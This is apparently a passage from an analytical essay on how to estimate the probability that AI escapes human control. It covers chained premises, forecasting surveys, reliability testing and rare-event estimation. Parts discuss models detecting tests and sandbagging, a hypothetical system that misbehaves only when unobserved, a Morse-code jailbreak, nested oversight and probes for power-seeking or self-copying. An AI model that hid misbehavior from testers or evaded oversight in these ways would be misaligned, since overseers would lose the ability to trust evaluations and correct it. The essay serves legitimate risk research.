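The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has newer figures relevant to premise 1. In April and May 2026, the institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely most of the panel was to agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert said 80 percent. Assuming the panel does reach that agreement before 2100, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance that it does so by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065.

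Multiplying these medians gives about 60 percent by 2065, close to Carlsmith's 65 percent by 2070, but the two estimates are for different events. An APS system has to beat the best humans, though only at some tasks that bring power, so it could arrive long before a system that can do every office job. However, an APS system also needs strategic awareness, which the panel's definition doesn't mention.

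The panel may also be underestimating the pace of progress. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80 percent success. METR, which runs this test, reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, while the survey was still open. Individual forecasts have also shifted. In *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026), only one forecaster moved his date closer during 2025, but everyone who changed a date between January and April 2026 moved it closer.

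All this changes the total less than one might expect. Raising premise 1 from 65 percent to certainty takes Carlsmith's product from 5.1 to 7.9 percent, which is the most that evidence about feasibility alone could do. Dates matter more if they change the probabilities of the later premises. Soares would give humanity much better odds if AGI came after 2070, presumably because there would be more time to work on alignment.

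The Hugging Face attack bears on premise 4 because it is the kind of warning shot that Carlsmith was counting on. Soares had predicted that people would waste any such warning. He cited the coronavirus, which he estimated did ten trillion dollars of damage without leading anyone to expect a worldwide end to experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but answered that Chernobyl and Three Mile Island did far less damage and still changed policy. If governments and companies respond to the attack as they did to those accidents, the probability of premise 4 should go down, and if they carry on as before, it should go up.

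### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares also objects to the method itself, which he thinks gives answers that are much too low. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named the error the multiple-stage fallacy. Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes his explanation that a forecaster has to judge each later stage by imagining a world in which all the earlier stages have already happened. Yudkowsky's example was the statistician and election forecaster Nate Silver, who had divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into stages. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver judged the late stages by his initial opinion of Trump, when he should have used the opinion he would hold after watching Trump win the early ones.

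Take two premises that each have a 10 percent chance when we consider them separately. If they are independent, the chance of both is 1 percent. But suppose that a single hidden fact would make both of them likely, so that the second has a 60 percent chance given the first. Then the chance of both is

10% × 60% = 6%.

Two premises can each have a 10 percent chance of being true even if the second has a 60 percent chance when the first is true, provided the second has about a 4.4 percent chance when the first is false. The chance that both are true is then 6 percent. A forecaster who multiplies the two 10 percent estimates gets 1 percent, which is too low by a factor of six even though each estimate is correct.

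With six premises, the error can be much larger. Someone who judges each of Carlsmith's premises separately at 21.5 percent and multiplies the results gets 0.01 percent. If each premise after the first really has a 50 percent chance given the ones before it, the answer is 0.67 percent, 67 times higher. Anyone who reaches the running example by multiplying has to show that each premise's probability stays low given that the earlier premises are true.

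Carlsmith agrees that a common cause could connect the premises, such as very rapid growth in AI capabilities or general incompetence in how institutions respond. He doubts that every pair of premises is connected this way, because the technical difficulty of alignment doesn't obviously depend on when AI arrives or how well governments react. The premises may still be connected through what we learn about the people making predictions, since pessimists who turn out to be right about the early steps deserve more trust on the later ones.

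Soares adds that people like to look reasonably uncertain, so they tend to put each step near 50 percent. With n steps, this pushes the product towards 1 in 2^n, which is about 1.6 percent for six steps and 12.5 percent for three, whatever the argument is about. Carlsmith's 5 percent is between these, and Soares worries that it comes mostly from the number of steps.

Carlsmith had also tried a version with three premises. He assigned 65 percent to feasibility, 35 percent to the difficulty of alignment and 20 percent to the rest, which again makes about 5 percent. This counts only slightly against Soares, because Carlsmith was used to thinking in six premises and had tried to keep his numbers consistent, so the shorter version was hardly a fresh estimate.

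Soares suggests a different check, which is to treat survival as the outcome that requires several conditions. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Assigning these probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent gives a 22.5 percent chance of survival and a 77.5 percent chance of doom, though none of the three estimates sounds extreme. Carlsmith found the example helpful but questioned whether survival really needs all three conditions. People might manage with less than 20 years, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. The same question applies to his own premises, but he thinks routes to doom that bypass them add only a little to its probability.

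Replacing the chain with one overall estimate doesn't remove these errors. Some outcomes require many things to go a certain way. Carlsmith's example is being hit by lightning next New Year's Day while a shark is eating you, shortly after winning the lottery. Anyone who estimated that probability without considering the parts would probably guess far too high. A holistic estimate of AI risk may likewise ignore a necessary step or count a common cause twice, and other people have no intermediate numbers to check for the mistake.

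Bates measured the difference in a survey of 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. He asked them for the probability of each step and for the overall probability of catastrophe from an out-of-control AGI, assuming that somebody builds one. The average answers to the separate steps multiply to 18.7 percent, while the average direct answer was 23.2 percent. Among the 14 who described themselves as experts, the figures were 29.6 and 39.1 percent. Multiplying did give lower results, as Soares would expect, but only by about a quarter. This is a weak test, because respondents answered both kinds of question in one sitting and may have tried to make their answers consistent. Still, it gives no reason to think that breaking up the question is enough by itself to turn a large risk into 0.01 percent.

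*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite error, which can arise when someone lists alternative routes to an event instead of necessary steps. If ten independent routes each have a 10 percent chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 percent. If the true figure for each is 2 percent, the total is 18 percent. Ten slightly alarmist guesses can therefore look like strong evidence. An estimate close to certainty is worth checking for this error, just as a very low one is worth checking for the multiple-stage fallacy.

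### Uncertainty about the inputs

Bates argues that the usual estimates are too high because people multiply single numbers even when they are very unsure of each one. To include that uncertainty, he simulated 5,000 possible worlds. For each world, he picked a respondent's answer at random separately for each premise, then multiplied the answers.

Because the draws are multiplied, a single low one makes the total low, however high the others are. For example, four draws of 60 percent followed by one of 10 percent give 1.3 percent, and a draw of 100 percent on the next premise would leave the total at 1.3 percent. About half of Bates's simulated worlds had a risk below 3 percent, and about 5 percent had a risk of 50 percent or more.

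Bates summarized the simulation's results with their geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n numbers, and got 1.6 percent. The ordinary (arithmetic) mean of unequal numbers is always higher. Because the draws for different premises were independent, the arithmetic mean here should be close to the product of the average answers, which is the 18.7 percent he started from. Bates puts the arithmetic mean at perhaps around 15 percent. The simulation therefore didn't lower the average risk, and the headline figure is low because it is a geometric mean.

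For decisions, the arithmetic mean is the one we need. Imagine that we live either in a world where the risk is 0.01 percent or in one where it is 20 percent, and that each is equally likely. The probability of disaster is

0.5 × 0.01% + 0.5 × 20% ≈ 10%.

The geometric mean is only 0.45 percent. Anyone who sold insurance at that price would expect to pay out about 22 times as much as they took in. If one of the worlds had no risk, the geometric mean would be zero, however dangerous the other one was. A commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk*, the forum version of the essay, asked whether a geometric mean over worlds could in any sense be someone's subjective probability. In the replies, another commenter defended a geometric mean of odds as a good default for the separate problem of combining different people's forecasts.

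Bates took his method from a paper on why we see no aliens, which helps explain what went wrong. Suppose a coin toss decided whether the universe has ten billion other civilizations or none. The average is five billion, yet there is a 50 percent chance that we are alone. The average is a bad guide to whether we are alone because it is a number of civilizations, and the question is about a probability. In the AI case, we are averaging probabilities, so their arithmetic mean is the probability we want.

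Drawing answers from different people also breaks up views that belong together. Suppose one respondent gives two premises 90 percent each and another gives both 10 percent. Multiplying each respondent's own answers gives 81 and 1 percent, which average 41 percent. If we mix their answers at random, the average falls to 25 percent. Bates concedes that his method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters", and the reviews of Carlsmith suggest that such correlations are strong. Soares and Kokotajlo, for example, are pessimistic at almost every step.

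Much of the essay holds up despite these objections. Bates preferred to present the whole spread of results rather than the 1.6 percent, and he is right that a middling average can hide the possibility that we live in either a fairly safe world or a very dangerous one. The spread supports his advice to spend more on finding out which, regardless of the average one prefers. In his data, the most informative question was whether people could contain a misbehaving AGI.

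His simulation does little to help the running example meet the 0.01 percent limit. Some of the simulated worlds have a risk far below that, but the 5 percent of worlds with a risk of at least 50 percent add at least 2.5 percent to the overall probability, which is 250 times the limit. As with the hidden flaw in training, a small chance of a very dangerous world is enough to exceed the limit.

### The chain as software

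The Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project turned Carlsmith's chain into an interactive model that runs in a web browser. Users choose a time frame and set the six probabilities with sliders, or load any reviewer's numbers. They can also replace each single number with a curve fitted to the spread of the reviewers' answers. With these curves, the model gives a 50 percent chance that an expert's overall estimate is below 1 percent and a 10 percent chance that it is above 15 percent. The 50 and 10 percent figures describe the spread of opinion among reviewers, not the probability of a catastrophe. Other sliders cover general arguments that don't use the chain, in case the whole model is wrong.

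With the software, forecasters can easily see how much a disagreement about one premise matters, but they still have to supply the inputs. At a workshop on the model, participants had trouble with the premises themselves. A trillion dollars of damage is an odd halfway point for a takeover that works quietly, through manipulation and economic pressure, or for one in which people willingly hand power to a system that only seems safe. Premise 3 caused more difficulty because, even if safe APS systems are much harder to build, a careful company might have one running while a reckless competitor has a dangerous one, and the safe system might help with defense. Premise 4 then has to cover that scenario, one where people have already reacted to warning shots, and one where a dangerous system improves too quickly for anyone to react. To give premise 4 a single number, a forecaster must estimate the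 chance of large-scale damage in each scenario and weight it by how likely that scenario is.

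## What past records and tests can bound before the system exists

A chain of premises still needs a probability for each premise, and measurement is the best source. Scientists have used measurements to estimate the probability of a few kinds of disaster that nobody has witnessed, and asteroid impact is the clearest case.

### Why the asteroid estimate works

The estimate extends the record of small impacts to large ones. Suppose, in round numbers, that impacts above some small energy happen four times a year, and each tenfold increase in energy makes them eight times rarer. Impacts above 10,000 times that energy then happen 4/8^4 times a year, or about once in 1,000 years. Above 10 million times that energy, the rate is 4/8^7 per year, or about once in 500,000 years.

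A rule of this form is a power law, and fitting one to past data does not make it reliable far beyond that data. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* gives an example from terrorism. Researchers had catalogued more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years and found that the death tolls followed a power law. titotal extended the trend to the whole human population and got a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from a terrorist attack in the next 50 years, but advised readers not to take this estimate very seriously. The trend holds over three orders of magnitude and would have to continue for seven more. If the line curved down very slightly, the estimate would be at least 1,000 times lower. The exponent of the power law also varied between 1.5 and 3 during the period. Over seven orders of magnitude, that difference changes the result by a factor of 10^(7 × 1.5),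 or about 30 billion.

The asteroid extrapolation is much more reliable because it rests on stable physics. The supply of asteroids barely changes from century to century, and asteroids don't react to what people do. But the calculation covers only the chance of an impact. As titotal points out, nobody can reliably estimate whether people would deflect the asteroid.

No strong rogue AI events are on record. There have been weak ones, such as the Hugging Face attack, but no known law relates their frequency to that of strong ones, whereas energy relates small impacts to large ones. Nobody can calculate how capable a system must be before people can no longer stop it, though physicists can estimate how much energy an impact would need to ruin agriculture worldwide. The process that produces rogue events also changes whenever a company trains a new model. Titotal suspects that a trend line fitted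 to deaths caused by AI so far would give a very low probability of extinction, but that line would describe current technology. Someone could easily get 0.01 percent this way without learning anything about the systems that people worry about.

### What a clean test record shows

Without a record of disasters, the next best thing is a record of tests in which nothing went wrong. Suppose that a system fails with probability p in each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.01 percent, this chance drops to 5 percent when

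n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956.

A tester who runs about 30,000 trials without a failure can claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.01 percent. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 47,000 in total to make the same claim.

Doctors use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on a complication's rate at 3/n after n operations without it. After 300 such operations, the rate is probably below 1 percent. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites medical researchers who recommend reporting such limits, because a complication that hasn't happened yet can still happen.

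The 95 percent describes the testing rule, which means that a tester who always follows it will approve a system with a failure rate of 0.01 percent or more at most one time in 20. How much a clean result should change someone's credence is a separate question. Kaur (2026) calculates this in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* for tests that try to provoke harmful answers from a model. If the two hypotheses are that the model gives harmful answers at a rate of 0.01 percent or at half that rate, a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of a well-known public set, lowers the odds of the higher rate by less than 3 percent. A single harmful answer nearly doubles those odds.

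At a rate of 1 percent, the clean result is instead the stronger evidence. Cutting the odds tenfold takes 458 clean trials if the rate is 1 percent, but about 46,000 if it is 0.01 percent. Kaur compared eight existing test suites with this standard and found them large enough for common kinds of harm but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

A limit of 0.01 percent per trial is also much weaker than the running example, which limits the total over all uses of all systems. If people use a system N times and each use carries a separate probability p, the total is about Np while it is small. To keep the total below 0.01 percent, p must be below 0.0001/N, and showing that takes about

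3 / (0.0001/N) = 30,000N

clean trials. Developers would have to test the system 30,000 times as much as people will ever use it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that deployed language models process billions of queries a day. One billion queries would call for 30 trillion clean trials.

Past trials give only limited support even to much less ambitious forecasts. Someone who starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, and then sees n trials without a failure, should assign a probability of (n + 1)/(2n + 1) to the next n trials also having no failures. This probability falls toward 50 percent as n grows.

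### Why the bound fails for an unbuilt system

The calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use, but users do things testers don't think of. The *Singapore Consensus* mentions a system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when asked in Morse code, a flaw researchers discovered only after the system's release. The problem is worse for strong rogue events, because the situation that matters most is a real opportunity to escape control. Testers have to stage a fake opportunity, since offering a real one would be reckless.

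The tested system must also be the one that people go on to use. A system that doesn't exist can't be tested, so all the evidence comes from weaker predecessors. Suppose one of these passes 30,000 tests of whether it will escape. It may have passed because it accepts control, or because it couldn't have escaped if it had tried. The *Singapore Consensus* judged in 2025 that AI capabilities were still insufficient for a loss of control, so inability could explain a pass by any system of that time. A successor that is able to escape needs its own tests, and the earlier results don't show how it will do on them.

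Lastly, the system must not behave differently when it detects a test. Researchers have found that leading language models can often tell a test from ordinary use better than chance. Kaur adds that models can deliberately underperform on tests they detect. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a new system would work against people, but only when it is sure that nobody is testing it. Such a system would pass the tests just as a safe one would, so after 30,000 clean trials, or 30 million, the probability would still be 1 percent, a hundred times the limit in the running example.

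A better test could lower the estimated probability of danger further than more trials with ordinary prompts can. Kaur gives the example of a test that provokes harm from a dangerous system 90 percent of the time and from a safe one 10 percent of the time. One clean run cuts the odds of danger to a ninth of their previous value, as would about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a harm rate of 0.1 percent. Three independent clean runs would bring the 1 percent in the previous example below 0.01 percent. But a dangerous system that passed once would probably pass again, so repeated runs of one test are hardly independent. And to know that the test catches 90 percent of dangerous systems, researchers need a collection of systems known to be dangerous. They can deliberately train models to misbehave and try the test on those, but they must then assume that a system that became dangerous by accident would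 react in the same way.

Testers may also fail to look for the right thing. An old way to estimate what they have missed is to count the kinds of failure that turned up exactly once. If 3,000 sessions contain six such kinds, roughly 6/3,000, or 0.2 percent, of further sessions should show a kind of failure that nobody has seen yet. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops upper bounds for this percentage. It checks them in 1,000 simulated evaluations, each drawing 3,000 sessions from a collection of 4,961 whose failures are already on record, so the true answer is known. The method is useful as long as future sessions come from the same collection, but a new system with new abilities changes the collection.

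### What aviation and nuclear engineers do instead

The same arithmetic applies in aviation. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure must be about 10 billion hours, so someone testing a single copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the average wait would still be 114 years.

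Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to extrapolate how a program's reliability improves as programmers fix its bugs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. At ten inputs a second, it needed to fall to about 3 in 10^15. If the fitted curve held, the program would get there once programmers had removed 23 bugs, but the last of these would show up so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

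They allow an exception for slow systems that can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to 1.3 years. But slower systems usually need more time per test, and somebody has to judge whether each result was correct. Both problems apply to AI, even though developers can run thousands of copies of a model at once and an agent may face a dangerous choice only rarely. If an agent spends a month on a project, one trial takes a month, and checking the work may take longer.

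Redundancy doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose that two monitoring programs each miss one dangerous act in 1,000. If they fail independently, both miss the same act only once in a million. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't establish independence at such low rates, because testing the pair together takes as many trials as testing any other one-in-a-million claim. That means about 3 million trials without a joint failure. A company that uses one AI model to watch another has the same problem, particularly if it trained both in similar ways.

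In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued that the requirements for critical software are often near or beyond the limit of the state of the art. They later recalled, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), that the 1993 paper grew out of requirements for a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. In *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, Strigini and Fenton (1996) wrote that it was still impossible to soundly demonstrate very high dependability before the software went into operation.

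Aircraft still fly because regulators and manufacturers treat two kinds of failure separately. For parts that wear out, manufacturers calculate the probability of failure from past records. For design errors in software, which are present from the start, they have relied heavily on prescribed methods of developing and testing the program. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on certain models for predicting software reliability, because those available "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". The one-in-a-billion figure is therefore partly a calculation and partly a target that engineers try to meet through careful work. Long service then provides evidence that tests before the first flight could not.

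Nuclear regulators work with less extreme numbers. A long-standing US benchmark is that the probability of core damage should be below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. The running example uses the same figure, but the benchmark covers only one reactor for one year. If each of the world's 400 or so reactors just met it, the chance of core damage somewhere would be about 4 percent a year. Operators justify their figure with probabilistic risk assessment. They draw a tree of the ways pumps, valves and power supplies could fail, insert failure rates from operating records, and add up the probabilities of the branches that end in core damage.

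This is close to Carlsmith's method, but with measurements in many places where he had to use judgement. Official estimates of this sort for other technologies have sometimes been badly wrong, but outsiders can at least check the inputs. AI developers have no table of failure rates for the parts of a neural network. Unlike a faulty valve, a system that works against people might also wait until several safeguards are down at once. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, recommend designing life-critical systems from the outset so that engineers can analyze them, with few interacting components whose failures are simple to model, but nobody designs large neural networks this way.

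Some researchers want AI regulators to demand a statistical certificate anyway. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes one based on Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that limits how far a measured failure rate is likely to lie from the true one. The formula is very conservative at low failure rates. Even with no failures, certifying a rate below 0.01 percent at 95 percent confidence takes ln 20/(2 × 0.0001²), or about 150 million trials, 5,000 times as many as the exact calculation requires. According to the paper, a developer might therefore have to abandon a model that is actually safe enough. A sharper formula would mostly fix this problem, but it would not answer the questions about real use and test awareness.

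### Extrapolating from common to rare behavior

Researchers have also looked for ways to learn more from each trial than a yes or a no. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal 9,999 times and a dangerous answer once. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, measure the probability that a query produces a dangerous answer, which they call the query's elicitation probability. They then estimate the highest elicitation probability to expect when people send far more queries than the developers tested.

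Their method starts from a regularity in the most dangerous queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Under certain conditions, extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts that −ln Q(n) shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. In this invented example it halves:

| Queries | −ln Q(n) | Probability for the worst query | Source |
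|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million | measured |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13.5% | forecast |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries would probably see no dangerous answer, yet could predict a serious problem at 100,000 queries. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest values in the test.

They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the truth in 86 percent of cases. Across all settings, the share was 72 percent and the average error in the logarithm was 1.7, or a factor of 50, so a minority of the forecasts must have missed by a very wide margin. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve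 to all the queries.

A second experiment is closer to rogue AI. The researchers generated 100,000 descriptions of roles for a model, such as a health assistant, and then gave it multiple-choice questions, each with an option to seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability that any role would give that option were off by 0.05 on average. When no role in the test had made the option more likely than not, the error rose to 0.14. The researchers caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match how it acts.

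The longest extrapolation in these experiments covers three orders of magnitude, since checking a longer one would take millions or billions of queries. Jones and colleagues think the line could continue much further, the assumption titotal warns about for terrorism. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, so a new kind of use could make the forecast wrong. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts of the worst case with a related method, but its forecast covered a set only a little over twice the size of the test.

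The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, studied a harder version of the problem, in which the model's answer to each input is fixed and the dangerous inputs are extremely rare. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) used three tiny language models, with one, two and four layers. The rare event was the model choosing a particular token, a word or piece of a word, as its next output. Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs and found tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then tested how well four methods could estimate these probabilities from only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of the events even once.

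Two of the methods use importance sampling. The tester draws inputs that are likely to trigger the event, then corrects for the bias. If an input is drawn 1,000 times more often than it would normally occur, each hit on it counts as a thousandth of a hit. The other two methods examine the network's internals. In the better of these, the tester records the network's internal state on many inputs, splits each state into two statistically uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the rare token.

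Importance sampling performed best, and every method beat ordinary sampling, though the simplest only barely. But importance sampling has to find actual inputs that trigger the event, which may be impossible if a system misbehaves only on a signal that nobody can guess. Wu and Hilton therefore still see promise in methods that analyze a model's internals. They suggest that these methods might one day expose a model that behaves well only in training, if the estimate covers a range of inputs wide enough to include anything the model could encounter in use.

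That is still a long way off. The experiments used strings of independently chosen tokens as inputs and single tokens as outputs, whereas the behavior people fear involves long plans and actions in the world. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, add that the original evaluation used the true probabilities to adjust each method's raw estimates, and nobody would have those probabilities in real use. They also found that recombining the two parts tends to produce overestimates, because uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

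One method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. A one-in-a-million event can be split into six steps, each with a 10 percent chance given the one before, and a tester can measure each of those chances with modest effort. This is again a chain of conditional probabilities, but here each probability is an observed frequency. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also uses rising thresholds of severity to estimate how often 12 language models consume extreme amounts of computing resources.

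*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that importance sampling and staged methods work by causing many failures during the test, which may itself be dangerous when the behavior is severe. Nobody should produce strong rogue events to measure how often they occur. All these methods also need an existing model and a behavior the tester has defined in advance. They could improve the estimates that go into a chain of premises, for example by showing how often an agent tries to get around its limits, but they can't supply the probability that people fail to stop a future system.

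### What developers report, and what Tegmark wants from them

The companies building these systems mostly describe the danger in words. Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, and the 2026 cards for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 use ratings such as "low" or "very low". Readers may take "very low" to mean anything from 1 percent to one in a million. A rating for one model also doesn't limit the total risk from all models, which can be much higher. Still, words may be more honest than numbers, because a few thousand tests could not come close to justifying a figure like "0.01 percent".

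Where developers do publish numbers, a zero can be hard to interpret. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined selected test results from several companies. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counted tasks on which the model had 30 attempts, and Google gave its Gemini model between 5 and 30 attempts depending on difficulty. None of these counts can be used directly in the formula for independent trials. Some reports of 0 percent omit the count or the rounding rule. If a company rounds to the nearest whole percent, its zero could represent any rate up to 0.5 percent, which is 50 times the limit in the running example.

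In September 2026, OpenAI proposed using safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The British defense ministry requires something similar from its software suppliers. Safety cases suit AI better than a single test score because they can combine tests with monitoring and security measures, and outsiders can challenge specific steps. They would also show where the argument depends on something that nobody has measured. But a safety case doesn't have to produce a probability, and a persuasive argument that one system is safe doesn't establish that its successors are.

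Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, wants developers to go further and calculate the probability of losing control before they release a highly advanced system. He calls this probability the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, one of the physicists who considered whether the first atomic bomb test might ignite the atmosphere. If several companies calculated it separately and published their working, the result could meet the first two conditions of the working standard. But the physicists had equations for how a fireball loses heat, and AI developers have nothing comparable for a system that resists control.

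One place to start is with particular methods of control. The *Singapore Consensus*, which Tegmark helped to write, recommends trying to quantify the success probability of each promising method. Its example is work at MIT on nested oversight, in which less capable AI systems oversee more capable ones. Suppose that there are three levels and that control holds only if every level succeeds. At 99 percent each, the chance that all three succeed is

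0.99^3 ≈ 97%,

which leaves a 3 percent chance of losing control. To get below 0.01 percent, each level would have to fail less than once in 30,000 times. Showing this by testing would take about 90,000 clean trials per level, and at the top level the system under test would be the new one, which may have reasons to let its overseers win.

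## Asking experts and forecasters for the number

Nobody can measure the probability that people lose control of a system that doesn't exist yet, so most published figures come from asking people for estimates. The median answer to questions about extinction or a comparable disaster has ranged from 1 in 30 million to about 50 percent, depending on the group asked and the wording of the question.

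### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 80 experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats, and 89 superforecasters. The superforecasters had a record of accurate forecasts on questions that resolved within about two years. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the four stages, in which the organizers rewarded accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The organizers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would together produce estimates that both groups could accept.

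A forecaster can't collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. According to Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, participants could therefore earn most of the prize money by persuading others, being right about smaller events such as a limited nuclear exchange, or guessing what other participants would forecast.

The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. These were the medians for extinction caused by AI:

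| By the end of | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Even the superforecasters' figure of 0.38 percent by 2100 is 38 times the running example's limit of 0.01 percent, and it leaves out cases where people permanently lose control without dying out. Part of the figure may reflect people using AI to kill, which isn't a rogue event, but misuse would have to make up more than 97 percent of it to bring the rest below the limit. The running example also has no end date, so the hazard rate would have to fall quickly for the total to stay under the limit. The superforecasters' medians imply a rate of about 0.0015 percent a year between 2030 and 2050 and 0.007 percent a year between 2050 and 2100, so they expected the danger to grow.

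Many superforecasters gave numbers much lower than the median. Their highest estimate for 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one, and some answered exactly zero. More than a tenth of the superforecasters gave a lower figure than David Thorstad, the most sceptical of Carlsmith's reviewers, who gave 0.00002 percent. A defender of the running example could therefore cite many skilled forecasters who agree, though not a majority.

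Four months of discussion hardly moved either group. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the results, say this would be puzzling if the participants had adjusted their estimates to each new piece of evidence, as ideal statisticians would. It is less puzzling if people with limited time and attention looked for evidence that confirmed their beliefs, and felt freer to do so when no outcome would embarrass them soon. In support, the researchers report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how much long-term risk other people saw in AI.

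That overestimate is fairly weak evidence of bias. People often assume that others think as they do, and most participants gave low estimates, so anyone with a high one was likely to guess too high for the rest. This may also explain why, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. The lack of feedback also makes somebody who gave AI a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone by 2100 as safe from embarrassment as somebody who said 50 percent. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have known outcomes so far, and all 38 were short-term.

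Several participants blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters more worried about AI, wrote that the organizers had spread the arguments too thinly over 59 questions. He would have preferred to focus on a few, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Another participant, commenting on the institute's announcement, recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting their own reasoning in the meantime. Their team had about a dozen members, most of them identified only by anonymous usernames.

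The experts may also have lacked relevant expertise or been unrepresentative. McCluskey didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he saw only part of the tournament. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. Among the experts, 42 percent had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that regards AI as a possible threat to humanity's existence, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. People who saw more risk in AI also tended to see more in pandemics and nuclear war, so part of the disagreement probably reflects a general outlook and has little to do with AI.

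Expectations about AI progress explain some of the gap. When the institute later asked the superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070, their median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.38 to 1 percent. That is still a third of the experts' 3 percent, which they gave without that assumption.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and only one topic. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other people in the effective altruism community had recommended the concerned experts. Because the researchers picked participants who disagreed strongly, the results don't measure how common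 either view is.

The participants read, argued online and held video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned expert spent 31. At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned expert gave 25 percent. At the end, the figures were 0.12 and 20 percent. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Six of the concerned experts lowered their estimates, and three did so because politicians and the public had started to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

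The groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues asked them to look for cruxes, questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and would change their minds. The rules of probability limit how useful a crux can be. Today's estimate has to equal the average of the estimates that someone would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. In one of their examples, a sceptic at 1 percent considers a question with a 20 percent chance of "yes". If "yes" would raise the estimate to 3.37 percent, "no" has to lower it to 0.41 percent:

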